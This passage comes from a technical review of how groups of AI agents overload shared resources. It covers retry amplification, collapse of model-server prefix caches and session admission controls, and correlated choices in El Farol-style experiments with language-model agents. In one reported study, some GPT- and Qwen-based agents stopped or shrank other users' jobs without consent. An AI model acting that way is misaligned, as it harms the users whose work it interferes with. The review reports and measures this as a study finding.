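The figure of 27 is a maximum, and real systems may stay far below it. Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, simulated a chain of five services that each retried up to three times. When 60% of requests failed at three of the services, their formula gave a maximum load increase of 10.3 times, but the load grew by a factor of only 1.34, mainly because full queues rejected requests. Retries still lowered the share of requests that succeeded, from 55.4% to 41.5%. Long timeouts also slow the growth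 in load. If each attempt times out after two minutes, 27 attempts would take 54 minutes.

Software teams rarely coordinate these layers. Mehan and Saluja found retry settings in 23 of 200 popular Python projects. None of the 23 coordinated its retries with other services, and of the 73 settings that stated a limit, 44% allowed more than five retries. Agent software stacks retries in the same way. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) had language models negotiate with one another, using software that retried up to ten times after hitting a rate limit and up to three times after a malformed answer. That allows up to 44 calls for a single decision. A provider that rejected every call would receive only 11, because the software makes the second kind of retry only after it gets an answer. There appear to be no published measurements of how much stacked retries multiply the load of many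 agents on a real server.

### Agents that give up and agents that rephrase

The formula treats requests as independent, but an agent makes its calls one after another, so its reaction to a failed call affects the load. In the earlier example, a service can complete 100 calls a second and receives 4.5 new sessions a second with 20 calls each, for a load of 90. Each call gets up to four attempts. If an agent abandons its task when the fourth attempt fails, a session during a storm produces 4 calls instead of 20. The load falls to 18 calls a second and the storm ends, but those tasks go unfinished. If the agent instead moves on to its next step and makes four attempts at each one, a session produces 80 calls and the load rises to 360. A developer who makes agents more persistent can therefore prevent the service from recovering on its own.

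Zhang and Wang's experiment resembles the second case, since new calls arrived whether or not earlier ones had succeeded. No one seems to have measured how real agents behave after repeated timeouts, or how that behavior affects a shared server.

Duplicate detection may also miss agents' retries. When Zhang and Wang let a retry join the original call, which vLLM was still running, clients received every reply, though some came late. Their software recognized a retry by the call's identifier and exact settings, and every retry in the experiment was an identical copy. The client library can send such copies, but *Why Retrying Fails* describes how an agent that retries as part of its own reasoning has the failed attempt in its context. Its next prompt is therefore different, and software that compares prompts would treat it as new work.

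Developers can attach an identifier called an idempotency key to a request so that the service can recognize a repeat even if the wording has changed. This works only if the agent reuses the key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether models do so in simulated software tasks where a tool call had timed out. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt described a second key as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other models reused the valid key every time. The study concerned duplicate actions, not server load, and there appear to be no published figures on how often agents rephrase a request after a timeout or how much work that adds.

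### A storm at a backup provider

In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) describe a retry storm against a commercial model provider. They were testing software that moves a conversation to a second provider when the first one fails. In an early version, 100 simultaneous conversations switched to Google's Gemini, whose free tier accepted 15 requests a minute. After each rejection, the software waited exactly two seconds and tried again, so the conversations kept retrying at the same time. Together they could send up to 3,000 requests a minute, 200 times the limit. The software eventually ran out of network connections and crashed, and none of the conversations kept its history through the switch.

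Pandey and Singh's evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that longer, randomized waits between retries are both necessary and sufficient to prevent such a storm. They came across the storm during development and did not measure it systematically, and the later successful runs used Anthropic instead of Gemini as the second provider. Retries alone also may not have kept the provider unavailable. At 15 requests a minute, 100 requests would get through in about seven minutes, unless rejected attempts also counted toward the limit. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalog of failures in services that rely on several model providers, includes the case, but its script for reproducing the storm only simulates a provider.

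## How a burst of agents can disable the cache of a model server

A model server can stay overloaded even when no client retries. A burst of new sessions can push older conversations out of the server's cache. The server then has to process those conversations again from the start, and this extra work can keep the cache from recovering after the burst ends. Three research groups published studies of this failure in November 2026.

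### What the cache saves

A language model retains nothing between calls, as Anthropic explains in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent therefore resends the whole conversation with every call, though only the latest exchange is new. The conversation includes the agent's instructions, the task, everything the model has written and the result of every tool the agent has used.

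Before a model can reply, it has to process the whole prompt and compute a set of numbers for each token, which it needs for processing all later tokens. A prefix cache stores these numbers, so if the next prompt begins with exactly the same text, the server processes only the new tokens. If something near the start of the conversation changes, the server has to reprocess everything after the change, because each token's numbers depend on the text before it.

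The cache saves more work as a session gets longer. In the experiments in *Inside the Trap* (Valse and Jannesari, 2026), the first prompt had 2,000 tokens and each later prompt was 650 tokens longer than the one before. The prompts of a 20-call session add up to 163,500 tokens, but with a working cache the server has to process only about 12,500 of them. With 40 calls, the figures are 587,000 and about 23,500. Doubling the number of calls multiplies the work by 3.6 without a cache, but by only 1.9 with one.

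Coding agents depend heavily on this saving. SyFI TraceLab, the website for the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues logged, reports that caches supplied about 96% of all prompt tokens. The share was 98% when a call followed a tool result, but 83% when it followed a message from a person, because people often replied after the cache had discarded the conversation. Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) of LiteLLM, whose software passes calls on to model providers, report that a software bug in July 2026 cut some customers' cache hit rates from about 90% to 25–45%, which doubled or tripled their daily spending.

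The stored numbers take up a lot of memory. For the 8-billion-parameter model that Huang and Liu used, they take up 144 kilobytes per token, or about 3.7 gigabytes for a conversation of 25,000 tokens. They occupy this memory even while the agent waits for a tool, because its next call will need all of them. When memory runs out, servers usually discard the stored numbers for the conversation that has gone unused for longest.

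Memory can therefore limit a server before its processing speed does. In *Contexture*, Hong, Lu and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent sessions on a server whose cache held 1.5 million tokens. As they raised the load, completions leveled off at 0.59 sessions a minute, at about the point where the cache first filled. With a cache half the size, the maximum was 0.35 sessions a minute.

### How the cache collapses

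Suppose a burst adds sessions to a busy server. Calls wait longer, so each session takes longer to finish, and new sessions arrive in the meantime. The combined context of all open sessions grows until it no longer fits in the cache. The server then discards cached conversations whose agents are still waiting for tools, and has to process them again when those agents return. This slows every call further, so more sessions accumulate.

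Huang and Liu measured this minute by minute. Their cache held 400,000 tokens, enough for about 18 sessions of average length. In one pair of runs, the sessions present needed about 60% of the cache before the burst and 140% five minutes after it ended. The server's prompt processing rose from about 1,100 tokens a second to 6,400. By the end of the run, the sessions present needed 480% of the cache. In the matching run without a burst, they never needed more than 83%.

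The collapse can be abrupt because servers discard the conversation that has gone unused for longest. If 20 sessions call in strict rotation and the cache has room for 18, that conversation is always the next one to return, so every call misses. Real sessions do not call in such a strict order, which makes the drop more gradual. On Lu and colleagues' server, the hit rate (the share of prompt tokens that the cache supplied) fell slowly from 95% to 80% as the combined context grew, then dropped to about 30% when the combined context reached roughly twice the size of the cache. Valse and Jannesari's server lost half its hits when the combined context was only 13% larger than the cache, so engineers have to measure the threshold on each system separately.

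### A model with two crossings

A simple fluid model describes how a short burst can have a lasting effect. It treats the number of sessions present, n, as a quantity that flows in and out:

dn/dt = λ − D(n),

where λ is the rate at which sessions arrive and D(n) is the rate at which they finish when n are present. With few sessions, D rises with n because the server has spare capacity. Once the cache starts to fail, D falls, and with the cache gone it settles at a low level.

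Suppose a session takes 5 minutes while the cache works, so n sessions finish at a rate of n/5 a minute. The rate peaks at 10 a minute with 50 sessions present, then falls linearly to 2 a minute at 90 sessions and stays at 2 for any larger number. If 6 sessions arrive every minute, arrivals equal completions when either 30 or 70 sessions are present.

The crossing at 30 is stable. If a few extra sessions arrive, the server finishes more than 6 a minute and the number of sessions falls back to 30. The crossing at 70 is unstable, because adding a session there lowers the completion rate below 6 a minute, and the number keeps growing. A burst that raises the number from 30 to 60 does no lasting harm, since the server then finishes 8 a minute. If a burst raises it to 80, the server finishes only 4 a minute, and an hour later about 320 sessions are present, although arrivals never exceeded 6 a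 minute after the burst.

Any arrival rate between 2 and 10 a minute is vulnerable in this way, but the size of the burst required depends strongly on the rate:

| Arrivals per minute | Sessions normally present | Sessions at the unstable crossing | Extra sessions that cause a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 85 | more than 70 |
| 6 | 30 | 70 | more than 40 |
| 9 | 45 | 55 | more than 10 |

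Valse and Jannesari measured a curve of this kind by starting a new session whenever one finished, so the number of open sessions stayed constant. Their server completed about 14 sessions a minute with 24 open, but only about 3 a minute with 48 open.

### Testing the loop on real servers

In a test by Lu and colleagues, a model server recovered from a 33% surge in arrivals but not from a doubling. The test used 216 recorded sessions with 7,108 calls. One graphics processor handled the prompts and another generated the replies. After the doubling, the cache hit rate fell from 95% to 27%, the median wait before a reply began rose from about 0.2 seconds to about 60 seconds, and goodput over the next hour was 17 sessions instead of 138.

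The processor that wrote replies also became congested, although it had little to do. The software reserved memory on that processor for each reply before the prompt had been processed. Calls still waiting for their prompts to be processed held two thirds of that memory, and the server wrote only half as many replies at a time as in the undisturbed run.

To test whether the accumulated sessions kept the failure going, Lu and colleagues sent a ten-minute burst of short sessions, then repeated the run with one change. When they terminated the 65 burst sessions still present at the end of the burst, the server recovered within two minutes. When they let those sessions finish, the last one left after about 25 minutes, but the server did not recover. The number of ordinary sessions kept growing, to 2.4 times the number in a run without a burst. The burst sessions therefore started the failure,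 and ordinary arrivals were enough to sustain it.

These were single runs on one model. Valse and Jannesari ran a replication with simpler sessions on five combinations of server software, graphics processor, cache size and model, at two arrival rates each. For each rate they generated three random sequences of arrivals and ran each sequence three times: unchanged, with 200 extra sessions in one minute, and with the same burst but a limit on the number of sessions admitted. They decided beforehand how to judge the outcome.

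All 30 servers that received the burst without a limit had no cache hits at the end of the run, more than two hours after the burst. The 30 servers that received no burst and the 30 that received it with a limit all stayed healthy. The runs reused the same three random seeds, so they are not 30 independent trials, but such a consistent result is hard to attribute to chance.

A burst of 200 sessions is large, equal to 12 to 38 minutes of normal arrivals. Valse and Jannesari looked for the smallest harmful burst on one of their servers. Bursts of 25 and 40 sessions had no lasting effect in any of three runs. A burst of 50 disabled the cache in one of three runs, and bursts of 60 and 100 disabled it in all three.

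Slow tools can cause the same collapse without any extra arrivals. When the researchers added 30 seconds to every tool call for 15 minutes, one of three servers collapsed. When the slowdown lasted 30 minutes, all three did. An average session made about 15 calls, so the delay lengthened it by about 7 minutes. By Little's law, this eventually adds about 40 sessions open at once, close to the smallest harmful burst. A slow website or database that many agents use could therefore disable the cache of a model server that is working normally.

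Valse and Jannesari watched 50 collapsed servers for a total of about 100 hours. No server that handled calls in order of arrival recovered on its own, but four of nine did when the software gave priority to calls with the most text still in the cache.

The sessions in these tests consisted of random text, and the models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and ran on one graphics processor. Real agents' tool calls are typically 15 to 33 times shorter than the tests assumed, but vary much more. Huang and Liu's evidence was weaker when they used a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, and the lengths and timings of recorded sessions. They saw a lasting collapse in one of four runs with a burst, but a longer run without a burst collapsed too.

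### Which loads are vulnerable

Lu and colleagues used a simulator to map the combinations of load and surge that cause a collapse. They expressed load relative to the arrival rate at which a server fails without a surge. At half that rate, a ten-minute surge to four times the normal arrivals was enough to disable the cache. Near that rate, a surge of 25% or 50% was enough, depending on the hardware. In two records of real traffic, the busiest ten minutes were 16–49% above the hourly average. Ordinary variation of this size would mainly endanger servers already running close to their limit.

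A larger cache raised the safe load but did not rule out collapse. One simulated system could survive a doubling of arrivals at loads of up to 9 sessions a minute, and up to 19.5 after the addition of main memory equal to 40 times the original cache. On real hardware, Huang and Liu found that four of six servers with extra cache in main memory still collapsed after a burst, but 40 to 60 minutes into the run instead of 20 to 25.

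Not every overloaded model server loses its cache. If the memory for writing replies fills up first, it limits the number of calls in progress, and the overload is an ordinary one. Lu and colleagues estimate that the cache fails first if

C < M/(2f),

where C is the size of the cache, M the memory for replies and f the share of sessions that have a call in progress. Slow tools reduce f and so make a cache collapse more likely. Adding processors to write replies increases M and has the same effect, so an upgrade that speeds up replies can expose a server to this failure. A fuller version of the rule identified all 17 simulated systems in which the cache failed first, but it also flagged 8 of the 19 in which it did not.

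The simulations also revealed a weakness in the fluid model, in which the completion rate depends only on the number of sessions present. When the combined context was 1.6–1.7 times the size of the cache, hit rates were 81–93% on servers that had never collapsed but 26–37% on servers that had, because the collapsed servers' caches held the wrong parts of the conversations. The cache may therefore not recover immediately when the number of sessions returns to a normally safe level.

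### How far arrivals must fall

In the fluid model, a collapsed server recovers once arrivals fall below the rate at which it still finishes sessions, which is 2 a minute in the example. This suggests that an operator could measure that rate on the failing server and cut arrivals to just below it. Lu and colleagues conclude that throughput in the collapsed state "sets the scale" of the necessary cut. Valse and Jannesari argue that this throughput can mislead because it depends on which sessions the server is working on.

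In a small example, one session a minute arrives at a server whose cache has stopped working. Each session's first call takes 1 minute to process. Half of the sessions then make a second call, which takes 4 minutes because its prompt is longer. An average session needs 1 + ½ × 4 = 3 minutes, so the server can handle only 20 of the 60 sessions that arrive each hour.

The server handles calls in order of arrival, and a session that continues rejoins the back of the queue. Let a pass be the time the server needs to work through everything in the queue at one moment. Because work arrives too fast, each pass is longer than the one before, and with these numbers the length settles into doubling every time. In a pass of 8 minutes, the server does the following work:

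- It handles the first calls of the 4 sessions that arrived during the previous pass, which lasted 4 minutes. This takes 4 minutes, and 2 of the sessions end.
- Two sessions arrived during the pass before that, which lasted 2 minutes. One of them has continued, and its second call takes the other 4 minutes. That session ends too.

The server finishes 3 sessions in 8 minutes, or 22.5 an hour, although it can sustain only 20. The rate is higher while the queue grows because many of the sessions are new, and their calls are short. If an operator sees the 22.5 and cuts arrivals to 21 an hour, the share of new sessions shrinks, the average call gets longer, and completions drop to about 20 an hour, so the queue keeps growing.

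The general equation follows the same steps. Let Δₙ be the length of pass n, Gₖ the share of sessions that make at least k calls, and cₖ the time the k-th call takes without a cache. Sessions that make their k-th call in pass n arrived k passes earlier, so

Δₙ = λ(c₁G₁Δₙ₋₁ + c₂G₂Δₙ₋₂ + …).

This is a renewal equation, the same form demographers use to relate births to earlier births. Valse and Jannesari prove that in their model the queue empties only if λ is below 1/(c₁G₁ + c₂G₂ + …). This bound is the server's capacity without a cache, and it does not depend on the throughput during the failure.

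They then tested the argument on real servers. Before the test, collapsed servers that received sessions at 1.65 times their no-cache capacity had been finishing them at 1.32–1.41 times that capacity. The researchers cut arrivals to 1.15 times no-cache capacity, which was below the earlier throughput. All three servers still had no cache hits 105 minutes later. At the earlier throughput, the backlog would have shrunk by 34 to 73 sessions an hour. Instead, it grew by 14 and 10 sessions an hour in two runs and shrank by 8 in the third, close to the model's predictions of +14, +10 and −9. After a cut to 0.85 times no-cache capacity, the backlog shrank slowly, and the model predicted full recovery about seven hours after the cut.

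These results rule out a constant throughput at the earlier level, but a server that finished sessions at exactly the reduced arrival rate would have fitted the 1.15 test about as well. The model made a more distinctive prediction for sessions that nearly all make 20 calls. Few new sessions then end early, so throughput should fall below the no-cache capacity instead of exceeding it. The model predicted that completions would almost stop after a burst, the burst sessions would finish in a wave about 65 minutes after they arrived, and throughput would then stay near half of capacity. At the higher of two arrival rates, the wave came after 62 to 65 minutes and throughput then settled at 47–57% of capacity. An operator who used that throughput to set the arrival rate would cut arrivals by far more than necessary.

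Huang and Liu's experiments also support using the no-cache capacity, which was about 0.013 sessions a second on their server. When they lowered the arrival rate on collapsed servers, the remaining work grew with 0.014 sessions arriving a second, stayed roughly level with 0.010 and fell with 0.006. Even at the lowest rate, the cache did not recover within two hours.

The two positions are closer than they first appear, because Valse and Jannesari's proof covers servers on which every call misses the cache, while Lu and colleagues' collapsed server still had a hit rate of 27%. In Lu and colleagues' simulations, some servers with extra cache recovered even though arrivals stayed above the throughput measured in the collapsed state. Such a recovery would be impossible under the proof. For a server that has lost its cache completely, a test with the cache switched off is the better guide to how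 far arrivals must fall for it to recover.

### Getting the cache back

Refusing new sessions can restore a collapsed server, but it is slow and turns away many sessions. Valse and Jannesari stopped all arrivals to four collapsed servers. A ten-minute stop on two of them turned away 56–59 sessions, and both stayed collapsed. An hour-long stop restored the other two but turned away more than 350 sessions each time.

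A limit on active sessions can restore the cache without turning any sessions away. In the fluid example, about 320 sessions are present an hour after the burst, and the server finishes 2 a minute. If the operator lets only 50 make calls while the rest wait, their contexts fit in the cache and the server finishes 10 a minute. With 6 still arriving each minute, the queue clears in a little over an hour. Stopping all arrivals instead would take nearly two hours to bring the number down to 90, where the cache starts to recover, and would turn away almost 700 sessions. The limit has to lie between the two crossings, at 30 and 70, because a lower limit finishes sessions too slowly to keep up with arrivals and a higher one lets the cache collapse again.

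Valse and Jannesari applied such a limit to nine collapsed servers, and all nine recovered. Cache hits returned within three minutes. The researchers removed the limit once no session was waiting, and the servers stayed healthy for the rest of the run at the same arrival rate. Delayed sessions waited 6 to 9 minutes on average.

It matters whether the limit applies only to new sessions. Huang and Liu let servers collapse and then switched on different controls. Some could also suspend a session that had already started, by holding back its next call:

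| Control | Servers that recovered | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 8 | – |
| Limit on new sessions only | 2 of 8 | 21–23 minutes |
| Limit adjusted to response times, with suspension | 5 of 7 | 14–25 minutes |
| Fixed limit on sessions, with suspension | 7 of 7 | at most 6 minutes |
| Limit on total context, with suspension | 7 of 7 | under 5 minutes |

When only new sessions have to wait, the sessions already admitted keep displacing one another's data from the cache, and each runs all its remaining calls at the slow rate. A suspended session can also lose its cached data, but this usually slows only its first call after it resumes.

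A limit on total context is also easier to set than a limit on the number of sessions. Huang and Liu sent a server short sessions for 30 minutes and then long ones. Limits of 22 and 34 sessions suited the short sessions but let the cache collapse when the long ones came. Limits of 10 and 14 prevented the collapse but made some short sessions wait, the longest for at least 13 minutes. A rule based on total context tokens avoided both problems. It admitted sessions while their combined context took up less than 75% of the cache, and suspended some when that share exceeded 95%. Huang and Liu point out that the idea is old, since Peter Denning proposed in 1968 that a computer short of memory should suspend programs until the rest fit.

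Lu and colleagues' controller, BASIN, acts earlier by predicting from a session's first call how large the conversation will become. It admits the session only if the predicted total fits within a budget. It favors sessions that arrived earlier or are likely to stay small, and it stores some conversations in spare memory on the processors that generate replies. It refuses sessions only if arrivals exceed the server's maximum rate for a long time.

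The researchers tested a simpler version, without the predictions, on four graphics processors. In four surge tests, its goodput was 1.2 to 1.7 times that of Continuum, an existing scheduler that tries to keep conversations in the cache during tool calls. An unprotected server collapsed in all four tests. On other hardware, where memory for replies ran out first, protecting the cache made little difference: BASIN completed 56.7 sessions an hour and Continuum completed 55.3. The full version has run only in simulation. The simulator was usually within about 10% of real measurements, but for one combination of rival methods it predicted 2.6 times the real server's goodput.

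Agents can also shorten their conversations. Hong and colleagues found that later tool results had superseded 64% of the tokens in the sessions they recorded, for example when an agent read the same file twice. But if old text is deleted, the server must process everything after it again. In one test, removing 2,000 tokens from a conversation of 64,000 forced the server to reprocess 41,000. Their software therefore deletes text mainly when memory is short or when the cache has already lost what follows. In eight test setups, this raised the number of sessions a server could handle at an acceptable speed by 20–73% over the best of several existing methods. A simpler method, which replaces old tool results with placeholders, did better in three of the eight setups but made agents less accurate at their tasks.

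None of these controls adds processing capacity. In one of Huang and Liu's tests with the larger model, limiting total context restored the hit rate to above 90%, but the queue kept growing because sessions arrived slightly faster than a healthy server could finish them. The clients in their tests and in Valse and Jannesari's never retried a slow call. Retries would add load while the server is processing every conversation from the start, so a real service could be harder to restore.

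## How similar agents overload a resource by choosing alike

Agents that reason alike can overload a shared resource even when average demand is well below its capacity. Economists and physicists studied the problem in simple games long before language models existed.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) describes the best-known of these games. Each week, 100 people decide independently whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 of them come, and they know only how many came in past weeks. Any forecast that everyone shares will be wrong, because all 100 go if they expect a quiet evening and none go if they expect a crowd.

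Arthur simulated people who each had several simple forecasting rules, drawn at random from a large pool. One rule, for example, predicted the same attendance as last week, and another predicted the average of the last four weeks. Each person followed whichever of their own rules had been most accurate. Attendance kept changing but averaged 60. If most people expected a crowd for a while, few came, and the rules that had predicted a crowd became less accurate, so fewer people followed them. Attendance averages 60 only if the rules differ enough. Arthur notes that if every rule predicted fewer than 60, all 100 people would go every week.

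Challet and Zhang, in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, simplified this into the minority game. An odd number of players each choose one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win. Players see only which side won in each of the last M rounds. Each has S strategies, tables that give a choice for every possible record of M rounds. Uneven splits are wasteful because more players could have joined the winning side. With 1,001 players, the splits became more even as M rose from 6 to 8 to 10. In another version, copies of the best player gradually replaced the worst ones, and the splits became extremely uneven.

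A longer memory helps partly because it allows more variety. *How To Attain Maximum Profit In Minority Game?* reports that N players do better than they would by choosing at random when

2^(M+1) ≈ N × S.

The left side is roughly the number of substantially different strategies, and the right side is the total number that the players hold. For 1,001 players with five strategies each, the two sides are equal when M is about 11. With M = 6 there are only 128 different strategies, so about 39 players hold each one and tend to move together. Adding players without adding variety can therefore push a group past a threshold. *Evolution in Minority Games I* describes a "maladaptive phase" beyond it, in which past results don't help a player predict the next winner.

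### How a weak correlation widens the swings in demand

Suppose each of N agents asks for a resource with probability p. Count an agent as 1 if it asks and 0 if it does not. The variance of this number is p(1 − p). By the definition of the pairwise correlation φ, the covariance between two agents is φp(1 − p). The variance of total demand is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, which gives

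variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)φ].

The table applies this to 1,000 agents with p = 0.5 and a resource that can serve 550 at once. Average demand is 500 in every row.

| Correlation φ | Standard deviation of demand | Rounds with an overload |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | under 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 52 | about 17% |
| 0.1 | 159 | about 38% |

The effect of the correlation φ grows with the number of agents. A correlation of 0.01 raises the variance by only 9% in a group of 10, but multiplies it by 11 in a group of 1,000 and by 101 in a group of 10,000. A small trial could easily miss this effect. Operators also can't rely on a large number of agents to smooth out demand. With 10,000 agents and room for 5,500, an overload would practically never happen if the agents chose independently, but it would happen in about 16% of rounds at φ = 0.01.

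Watching one agent reveals p but not φ, though a tester can still learn something about φ by varying what the agent reads. Suppose all agents read the same message and then decide independently, but the message affects their probability of asking, q. The covariance between two agents then equals the variance of q across messages, so

φ = variance of q / [p(1 − p)].

If half of the messages raise q to 0.55 and the other half lower it to 0.45, φ is 0.01. Such a small difference would be hard to notice in one agent, but it would overload the resource in the example in about 24% of rounds. (The table gives 17% for the same φ because it assumes that demand follows a bell curve, whereas here it has two separate peaks.)

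### How alike language models choose

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models and 301 people open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a color. Two copies of the same model gave the same answer 58% of the time, and two people did so 14% of the time. When the instructions rewarded different answers, copies still agreed 27% of the time and people 4%. The models often reasoned correctly that they should choose something obscure, but copies often chose the same obscure answer. Agreement was lower between different models, and when the researchers gave the models different personas or raised the temperature, which makes a model's output more random.

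Agents can also move together because they react alike to the same information. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads every day. A trip took 20 minutes on an empty road and 100 minutes if everyone used it. An even split would give an average of 60 minutes, and coin flips would give 60.8. The agents knew their own recent travel times, and the researchers varied what else they read:

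| Daily message | Average travel time | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 min | almost all changed roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 71 min | swung back and forth less strongly |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 min | stayed close to an even split |
| The same, plus a warning that many drivers may switch to it | 95 min | about 96% stayed on the crowded road |

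A forecast of a quiet night at El Farol would draw a crowd, but the warning had the opposite effect. Hardly any agents took the emptier road, apparently because they expected others to take it. An agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, yet none of the ten groups broke out of this pattern in 100 rounds. Groups of 20 people who received the same warning averaged 62 minutes. Some people usually took the recommended road and others usually avoided it, which may have kept the roads balanced.

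The size of the effect depended on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Agents that choose alike can also do worse than participants who choose differently. In mixed groups of 15 GPT agents and 5 people, the people learned to take the road the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a similar experiment by the same team with two simulated servers. Nine agents each had one job left and one chance to submit it. Server A could take six jobs and server B two, so the group could complete at most eight. All nine agents read a correct report that A had recovered from a failure. With four of the five models tested, nearly every agent chose A, and the groups completed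 about six jobs. Agents running the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, mostly chose B, and their groups completed about five.

The agents read the same text and responded with the same probabilities. They could not copy each other because they could not see one another's choices. The researchers estimated the probabilities from earlier runs and used them to predict how many jobs a new group would complete, assuming its members chose independently. Where the agents' choices varied at all, the predictions were off by an average of 0.056 jobs. Giving one agent the exact shared prompt many times could therefore have revealed the problem before anyone ran a group. This would be harder over many rounds, because the prompts then depend on what the group has already done.

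Even the format of a message can matter. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents on a circle moved forward, moved back or stayed put after reading where the others were. GPT agents always lined up when they read the positions as numerical summaries, but never when they read them as histograms. Claude agents did the reverse in one of the two settings. An estimate of φ is therefore specific to a model and prompt, and changing either could make it useless.

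### Do more capable agents do worse?

Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable models overload a shared resource more often. They base this on groups of four agents, in which larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Their experiment used a version of the El Farol problem, with groups of three or four agents in 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds. An agent gained a point for asking when there was room or staying away when there was not, and otherwise lost one. If three agents shared one place and each asked at random with a one-in-three chance, so that average demand equaled capacity, they would overload the resource in 25.9% of rounds.

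The researchers also sorted all 154 agents into three types by their behavior:

| Type | Share of agents | Rounds in which they asked | Average longest wait for the resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48% | 85% | 35 rounds |
| Aggressive | 27% | 59% | 11 rounds |
| Conservative | 25% | 20% | 74 rounds |

The paper calls these types "tribes", but the agents never communicated and did not know who the others were. A clustering algorithm produced the types afterwards.

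These overloads do not show that the agents acted together, because four independent agents that each ask in 74% of rounds would overload two places about 72% of the time. Frequent asking without correlation also fits other results in the paper. When all three agents in a group had the same personality prompt, overloads ranged from 25% of rounds for cautious agents to 89% for optimistic ones. On Mori and Johnson's measure of how independently the members acted, where 3 means no correlation, these groups scored between 2.88 and 2.98, compared with 2.80 for a group that flipped coins. Unlike correlation, a tendency to ask too often can show up in a test of one agent.

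The comparison between small and large models is weak too. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, which are now old, and the runs differed in their personality prompts and in how the researchers added randomness. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. An overload requires at least three of the four agents to request the resource, so if 72.5% of rounds are overloaded, agents must contribute to an overload in at least 54% of rounds on average. Yet the paper classifies 19 of the 20 large-model agents in groups of four as Aggressive, a type whose members contributed to an overload in only 21% of rounds on average.

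Other experiments show no consistent effect of capability. When Ballestero and colleagues rewarded copies of a model for giving different answers from each other, copies of the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 11–12% of the time, compared with 39% for GPT-4o and 93% for the small model Gemma 3. In the road experiment with the warning, the average trip fell from about 92 minutes to 70–75 when GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before choosing. But agents running a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, crowded onto one road when they reasoned, even without the warning.

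### One agent for each user

Separate agents can also use a resource badly because none of them takes charge of dividing it. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which each user had their own agent with a single coordinator that served everyone. They built four settings in which users competed for something limited:

- Researchers shared a budget for model calls that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result and the team 30%.
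- Programmers shared one or two machines for testing code before a release deadline. The coordinator achieved 92% and the team 81%.
- Urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. The coordinator met the needs of 84% of them, including a new appointment for anyone they displaced, and the team did so for 71%.
- Personal assistants arranged a shared food order or booking in which one user had a special request. The coordinator honored the request about twice as often as the teams did.

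The team members in these figures could exchange messages. In the budget setting, Opus 5 teams that could not achieved only 7%.

Many agents did nothing rather than rush for the budget at once. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures can't be used to locate a threshold because the study tested only three team sizes, with different scenarios for each. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models also interfered with one another, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run.

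In the assistant setting, the agent that placed the order had nearly always received the special request but had read it in only 47–67% of cases.

These experiments measure how much worse results get when decisions are divided among agents. Results would still be worse if the agents' choices were uncorrelated, because a coordinator sees every request and can rank them, while each team member starts with only its own user's request and has to learn about the others.

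### When agents share a resource well

Clear rules closed most of these gaps. The clinic's team of Opus 5 agents succeeded with 95% of patients, more than the original coordinator, when told not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on what other callers reported and to book before ending a call. Teams sharing the testing machines reached 97% of the best possible result when they had a leader, knew the release manager's priorities and dropped the least important change at the start. However, the researchers ran this version only five times per scenario. In the budget setting, adding a leader helped teams of every size. When told to rank jobs by value, led teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator, but led teams of sixteen did not.

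Agents can also share well without a leader if they have different information. In the server experiment, Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a random number without saying what it was for. When all nine agents in a group had different numbers, groups of GPT-6.1 Sol and groups of Gemini each completed an average of 7.25 jobs. When all nine had the same number, the averages were 5.1 for Sol and 5.5 for Gemini. Both arrangements used the same set of prompts and differed only in how the researchers distributed them among groups. Sol agents with high numbers tended to choose server B, so different numbers split the group across servers. Claude Haiku 5.5 agents ignored the numbers and all chose A, so this kind of randomization does not work for every model.

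Warning only some of the agents had a similar effect. In groups of 20 agents that otherwise read yesterday's travel times, the average trip took 71 minutes when none received the warning, 65 when five did and 95 when all 20 did.

Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) found in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* that the way agents receive their history also affects how evenly they split between options. They had 18 GPT-4o agents repeatedly choose between two equally good routes. When the agents read a full transcript of earlier rounds, only about 15% of them took the quieter route on average. When they read a summary, about 40% did, close to the ideal 50%. Agents also changed routes less often when they saw only their own past choices instead of everyone's. This may be because a record of the whole group gives every agent the same information, while personal histories differ.

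### Acting in the same second

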